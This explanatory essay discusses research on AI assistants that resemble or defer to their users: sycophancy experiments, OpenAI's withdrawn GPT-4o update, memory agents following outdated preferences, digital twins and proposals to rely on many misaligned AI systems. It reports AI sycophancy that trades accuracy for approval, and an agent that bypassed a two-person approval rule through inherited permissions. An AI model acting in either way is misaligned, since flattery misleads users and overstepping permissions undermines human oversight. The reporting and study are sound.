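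Here a difference in aims helps the user, but she chose that difference because she wants manuscripts to be on time. A serving assistant could do the same job without caring about deadlines itself, if she told it to be strict and to stay strict when she wavered. It would then be following her earlier wish over her later one, as Ulysses's crew did.

### Can imperfect alignment make AI safer or more capable?

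Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, makes a much broader claim about imperfect alignment. He argues that no one can build a powerful, generally intelligent agent that is also perfectly aligned. He contrasts safety attributes, such as obedience, honesty and transparency, with performance attributes, such as autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning. In his view, even a robot waiter would need all the performance attributes he lists, or it would keep making bad choices and asking for instructions. But an agent that can form its own plans can also deceive and disobey, and continued learning might erode the good behaviour its makers gave it. He therefore proposes a lower standard, behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

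The argument about one user is that a perfectly aligned assistant is too much like her. Minai argues that a useful agent would be too independent for anyone to align perfectly. Neither claim supports the other. An assistant can miss different misprints than the editor does without having goals of its own, as a spelling checker does. Minai also infers how well aligned an agent can be from what it could do. A human proofreader could insert errors on purpose, but that doesn't show that she wants to. His worry about learning is stronger, since an agent's values might change over time, but it would apply equally to an assistant that began as an exact copy of its user.

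Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, go further and recommend some misalignment as a safeguard. They argue from results in logic and computer science that full alignment is impossible, because nobody can completely predict or control a system general enough to compute anything computable. They therefore favour many AI systems with different and partly conflicting goals, which would compete and keep any one of them from dominating. (Even if no method can predict every such system, a particular assistant might still be aligned.)

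Their case for safety in numbers resembles the case for an independent checker. If each of *n* systems independently has a probability *p* of turning harmful, the probability that all of them do is *pⁿ*. With five systems and a probability of 0.1, that is one in 100,000. But this estimate depends on independence, which the researchers justify by assuming that designers give the systems unrelated objectives. If there were a 1% chance that all five shared a flaw that made them harmful, perhaps from similar training data, the probability of all five turning harmful would be at least 1%. Even if the systems are independent, the chance that at least one of the five turns harmful is about 41%, so the plan also requires the others to be able and willing to stop it.

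The researchers had chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and Grok, debate questions such as how to end the exploitation of the Earth's resources, while a human or other models tried to change their opinions. They found that opinions varied more among open models than among proprietary ones. A debate can show whether chatbots' opinions differ and how easily they change, but not whether one system would restrain another that had real power.

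The proposal also doesn't follow from the advantages of a helper who differs from the user. The independent checker is useful because he and the writer both want a clean text but miss different mistakes. If he wanted to leave some mistakes in, she would have to check his corrections as well as her own draft.

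## Do today's assistants copy their users, and does it make them worse?

In *How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*, the Greek essayist Plutarch says he has no use for a friend who changes when Plutarch changes and nods when he nods, because his shadow does that better. He wants a friend who tells the truth and makes up his own mind. He adds that flatterers will copy even a weakness. When the tyrant Dionysius was losing his sight, the flatterers at his table pretended to be losing theirs, bumping into one another and knocking over the dishes.

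Today's assistants copy some things about their users. Many lean towards a user's opinions, and some repeat the user's past choices. Researchers have also built language models that are meant to answer as a particular person would.

### Changing the answer to please the user

Plutarch suggested testing a suspected flatterer by pretending to change your mind and seeing whether he changes his too. Researchers use a similar test for sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked a chatbot factual questions and then had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a different answer. They also measured how often the chatbot agreed with a user's stated views on debatable questions. They used GPT-5.4-mini throughout and varied only its instructions.

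| Instructions | Agreed with the user's view | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The chatbot was right much less often with no special instructions than when it was told to put accuracy first. Its knowledge was the same in both cases, so most of the difference must come from deferring to the user. Similarly, the chess network that blundered when given a low rating could have played better.

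Developers can make a model more sycophantic without meaning to. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

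Before release, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

A thumbs up records what a user liked at the time, which in Gabriel's terms is a revealed preference. The update shows how badly such a preference can represent what people want. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. A commentary on jasmi.news described the episode as a conflict between what people say they want from AI and the responses they reward with a click. The update moved the model closer to the responses people reward, at the expense of what they say they want.

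### What agreement does to a user's judgement

It is easy to check whether a chatbot has given in to a user on a fact, but harder to check when the user describes a quarrel and asks whether she behaved badly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared chatbots with people. Across 11 models, the chatbots endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

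Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel they had been in. The chatbot was either sycophantic or less ready to take their side. The sycophantic one endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do. People who talked to it rated themselves about 25% more in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends, than people who talked to the other one. They also trusted their chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

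Nobody knows who was at fault in these real quarrels, so some of the people who became more confident may have been right. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves as someone Reddit readers had blamed in a quarrel, so added confidence was probably a mistake. Sycophancy made these participants feel more in the right by 62% and 43%, a larger increase than in the real quarrels.

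A chatbot can also mislead a user by choosing which examples she sees. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to work out a rule about numbers, which was that they were all even. People who saw random examples of the rule discovered it 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as people who used an ordinary chatbot. Suppose someone has seen 2, 4, 6 and guesses that the numbers go up by two. An assistant supporting her guess might offer 8, 10, 12, which fits both her rule and the real one, so it can't show her which is right. Seeing 14, 2, 30 would show her that her guess was wrong, because it fits only the real rule.

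These results suggest that a sycophantic assistant is worse than a more independent one, but they don't show that it is worse than no assistant. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) made that second comparison with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it.

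Among people who used the chatbot, those who leaned in opposite directions made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than their counterparts who had no chatbot. The chatbot therefore didn't simply strengthen people's leanings, which would have pushed them further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the opposite. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people slightly more accurate. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but it still didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot.

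Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect flattery from chatbots and make allowances for it. Suppose the editor shows an assistant some chapters of her own novel. Half of them are good, and she hopes to hear that each one is. The table shows how likely a chapter is to be good, given what the assistant says about it.

| Assistant | Praises a good chapter | Praises a bad chapter | Chance it is good after praise | Chance it is good after criticism |
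|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Flattering | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 50% | It never criticises |

She can still learn from the flattering assistant if she knows how it behaves. Its praise is weak evidence, but its criticism is stronger evidence than the impartial assistant's. Only the assistant that copies her opinion exactly is useless to her. The chatbot in the experiment was like the flattering assistant, because it favoured people's leanings but still told them things they hadn't considered.

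But the editor has to know that the assistant flatters. If she mistook the second assistant's praise for the first's, she would be 80% sure of a chapter when she should be 61% sure. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a small study of beginners solving problems with chatbots, most participants could not tell a sycophantic chatbot from a less sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that choices converged less among people who used AI less often.

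The effect of flattery may also depend on the subject. An assistant usually has more information about investing than its user does, so it can add something even when it flatters her. But its only information about a quarrel is what she has told it, which may be why flattery did more harm in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

### Is an assistant better if it resembles its user?

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) tested resemblance in personality and in opinion in the same experiment. The researchers recruited 1,000 people in the UK, measured how extroverted they were, and asked each for an opinion on one of five subjects, such as higher taxes for the rich or the use of animals in research. Each person then discussed that subject for three to five minutes with a version of GPT-5 that the researchers had randomly assigned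 to be extroverted or introverted, and to argue for or against the proposal.

Afterwards, the participants rated the assistant on five-point scales. The first two columns of the table show how strongly participants' support for the proposal was associated with higher ratings. The third column shows how strongly their extroversion was associated with higher ratings when the assistant was introverted.

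| Rating | Support, assistant argued for | Support, assistant argued against | Extroversion, introverted assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.23 | −0.20 | 0.18 |
| Trust | 0.29 | −0.24 | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction | 0.22 | −0.14 | 0.24 |

People rated an assistant higher on every measure, including warmth and persuasiveness, when it shared their opinion. Sharing their personality did not have the same effect. Introverts rated the introverted assistant lower than extroverts did, while both groups gave the extroverted one similar ratings. Eder and colleagues suggest that an introvert may struggle to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner. People may also expect chatbots to be outgoing, since most of them are. None of these effects was large. The strongest correlation in the table, 0.29, accounts for about 8% of the variation in ratings.

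The higher ratings don't show that an assistant was any better when it shared the user's opinion. The assistant that argued for a tax had the same instructions whether it was talking to a supporter or an opponent, so when supporters rated it more competent, most of the difference must have come from the raters. Participants also misjudged the assistants' influence. They found an assistant that shared their opinion more persuasive, but changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed with them.

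Changing one's mind isn't necessarily a benefit either, because the researchers chose the assistant's side at random. To find out whether a matching assistant helps people, we need to measure something other than their opinion of it. Naveed and Fain did this by having 198 people write two emails, one complaining to a shop and one about noisy neighbours, with feedback from different versions of their chatbot. A separate group of 200 people discussed political questions with it. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But the quality of the emails didn't differ significantly between versions, so the ratings didn't indicate how much the chatbot had helped.

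That result doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless. Each version had only about 50 writers, too few to detect a small difference, and a complaint about headphones gives an assistant few chances to mislead anyone.

More flattery doesn't always please people more. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary chatbot and versions instructed to be sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred a chatbot with the usual amount of sycophancy to one with less. All three results would make sense if chatbots already agree with people about as much as people like.

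### When a single choice becomes a habit

An assistant that remembers its user has more of her opinions to agree with. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students and used them to test how knowing about the user changed five models' personal advice. A short profile of the user made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more agreeable, Claude Sonnet 4 33% and GPT 4.1 Mini 16%. It made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. Gemini and Llama also became more agreeable after artificial conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so copying her can't explain the whole effect.

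Agents that book and buy things can also remember what a user did and do it again. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a paper on how people and AI agents adjust to each other, gives an invented example of how this could go wrong. Someone is booking a work trip when the company's payment account is unavailable. She tells her agent to use her personal card this time and plans to claim the money back. The agent suggests the same card for later trips, and she agrees because it is convenient. She now routinely pays for her employer's travel and has to claim the money back each time.

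Suppose she accepts whichever card the agent suggests 90% of the time. If it suggests her personal card on ten trips, she will accept about nine times, and she would have accepted the company card just as often. Her acceptances are therefore no evidence of which card she prefers, though the agent might take them as evidence that she prefers her own. The editor at least started ordering the sandwich herself, whereas the agent helped create this habit.

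Long and Chilton suggest that the agent should ask whether to switch back once the company account is available again. To do that, it has to remember both that she used her own card and why. A similar problem has already occurred with permissions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a catalogue of such failures, reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's special permissions and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve a change.

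Current agents often follow a preference that the user has since changed. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents conversations in which a user changed her mind, and then a request that depended on her new preference. Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the old preference 56% of the time even with the whole conversation available. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 16% of the time with the whole conversation, but between 22% and 49% of the time when it relied on separate memory systems, which store parts of past conversations and look them up later.

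Forgetting caused only some of the errors. One memory system gave Qwen both the old and the new preference in nearly every case, but Qwen still answered correctly only about a quarter of the time. Xiang and colleagues also told the DeepSeek agents to use memory only when appropriate. This helped some of them when a memory conflicted with the evidence, but made all of them worse at using preferences that still applied. More capable models may do better at both.

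An agent can also apply a current preference in the wrong situation. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reports that agents with a file-based memory were better at noticing changes in what users wanted, but still applied preferences in situations where they didn't belong. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests for a related fault, in which an assistant returns to a preference so often that the user tires of it. An agent with both faults might order the editor a cheese sandwich every day and order the same for her guests.

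### Do agents inherit their users' mistakes?

These tests show agents repeating choices that no longer suit the user, but they don't test whether agents pick up the user's weaknesses. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) comes closer to testing that. In its experiment, people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained for them as buyers and sellers. An agent's results depended partly on who had written its instructions. The writer's gender and personality helped predict how well the agent did, even though it had no information about either.

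So people can pass some of their traits on to an agent just by telling it what to do. But the agents didn't simply bargain as their users would have, because some of the patterns were the reverse of those found when people bargained with each other. Some people in the study were also much better than others at getting an agent to pursue their goals. Someone who can't explain what she wants may therefore end up with a poor agent, even if it negotiates better than she does and copies none of her tactics.

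Some of an agent's mistakes may have nothing to do with its user. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) considers whether shopping agents have biases of their own that sellers could exploit. If the editor's agent always bought the first product on the page, it could waste her money because of a bias she doesn't have.

### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a model meant to respond as a particular person would. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues built one for each of 1,052 people by giving a language model a long interview with that person about their life. The twins reproduced people's answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

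A twin that answers survey questions doesn't do anything for the person it is modelled on, but Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, studied agents that made decisions for people. They asked 267 people to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices, and another received the person's instructions. Ellis and Huang then compared each agent's choices on 13 new pairs with the person's own.

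The agent given her past choices matched 74% of her new ones, and the agent given her instructions matched 71%, a difference of less than half a question out of 13. Just two past choices predicted new ones as well as the written instructions did. Instructions written by an AI system worked about as well as all 13 choices, which suggests that people had trouble putting their preferences into words. When people had to pick one of the two agents to choose for them, they picked the better one no more often than chance.

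The study measured how often people and agents made the same choices, not how well the agents served them. In some pairs of lotteries, one was better whatever the person's attitude to risk. If she misread the question and chose the worse one, an agent could match her only by choosing it too.

Suppose that, on reflection, a person would endorse 80% of her own choices between two options. A perfect twin would match her every time, so she would endorse only 80% of its choices. An assistant that always chose what she would endorse would match her only 80% of the time. An agent that matches 74% of her choices, as Ellis and Huang's did, could choose what she would endorse anywhere from 54% to 94% of the time. The figure is 54% if the agent differs from her only where she chose well, and 94% if it differs on all of her mistakes and a few of her good choices.

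Other pairs of lotteries tested an inconsistency economists have known about since the 1950s. Many people prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the same as the first with both chances divided by four, so on the standard theory of rational choice nobody should switch. An accurate twin would switch when its user did. Whether an assistant should switch too depends on whether the user's preference for certainty is a taste or a mistake, as with Kate's cautious restaurant booking.

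### The case for personalisation

Giving everyone the same assistant would be a poor response to these problems. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that a standard chatbot isn't neutral. Its manners and values often come from the feedback of fewer than a hundred people, who follow rules set by a few developers. For example, one system gave priority to Western customs when asked what a wedding looks like.

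Kirk and colleagues describe personalisation as a change in what a language model's predictions depend on. An ordinary model gives the probability of the next word, *wₜ*, given the words before it, and a personalised model also takes account of the user, *Uᵢ*:

*p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)* becomes *p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, Uᵢ)*

Under the formula, the output depends on the user but need not resemble what she would have written. Both a copy of her and a tutor that explained things differently to each pupil would fit it.

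Many of the benefits that Kirk and colleagues expect depend on the assistant knowing its user, not on it being like her. An assistant can tutor a pupil better if it knows what she hasn't yet understood, provided it understands the subject. If it knows a patient's medical history, it can give her a more useful summary of a new treatment. People could also finish tasks with fewer instructions, get answers in the style and length they like, and have more control over how the assistant behaves.

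Another benefit is respect for users' values, which is the one that could most easily turn into sycophancy. A vegetarian who asks for a recipe should get one without meat. But if she asks whether vegetarians live longer, her assistant should give her the same evidence it would give someone who eats meat. Kirk and colleagues list reinforcing people's biases as a risk, along with dependence, loss of privacy and the effort of training one's own assistant. They don't assume that a personalised assistant will do what its user would endorse on reflection, least of all when it learns from her behaviour without asking her.

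### What the developers say they want

Neither of two leading developers says it wants its assistant to copy the user. OpenAI publishes its intentions in its Model Spec. The October 2026 version puts faithfulness to human intent first, and treats a person's instructions as normally the best evidence of what she values. Because that evidence can be misleading, the assistant has some room to recognise that an instruction doesn't express what she wants. The editor's instruction to approve a proof at 11 p.m. might be an example.

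Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Claude should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally and consider the goal behind it. Claude should also give weight to a user's long-term wellbeing while respecting her right to make decisions about her own life. By the constitution's standard, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. This standard uses an idealised preference, so it risks paternalism.

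Both documents describe something close to a serving assistant, but developers also have to train one and check that they have succeeded. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released its GPT-4o update in April 2025, but OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding one.
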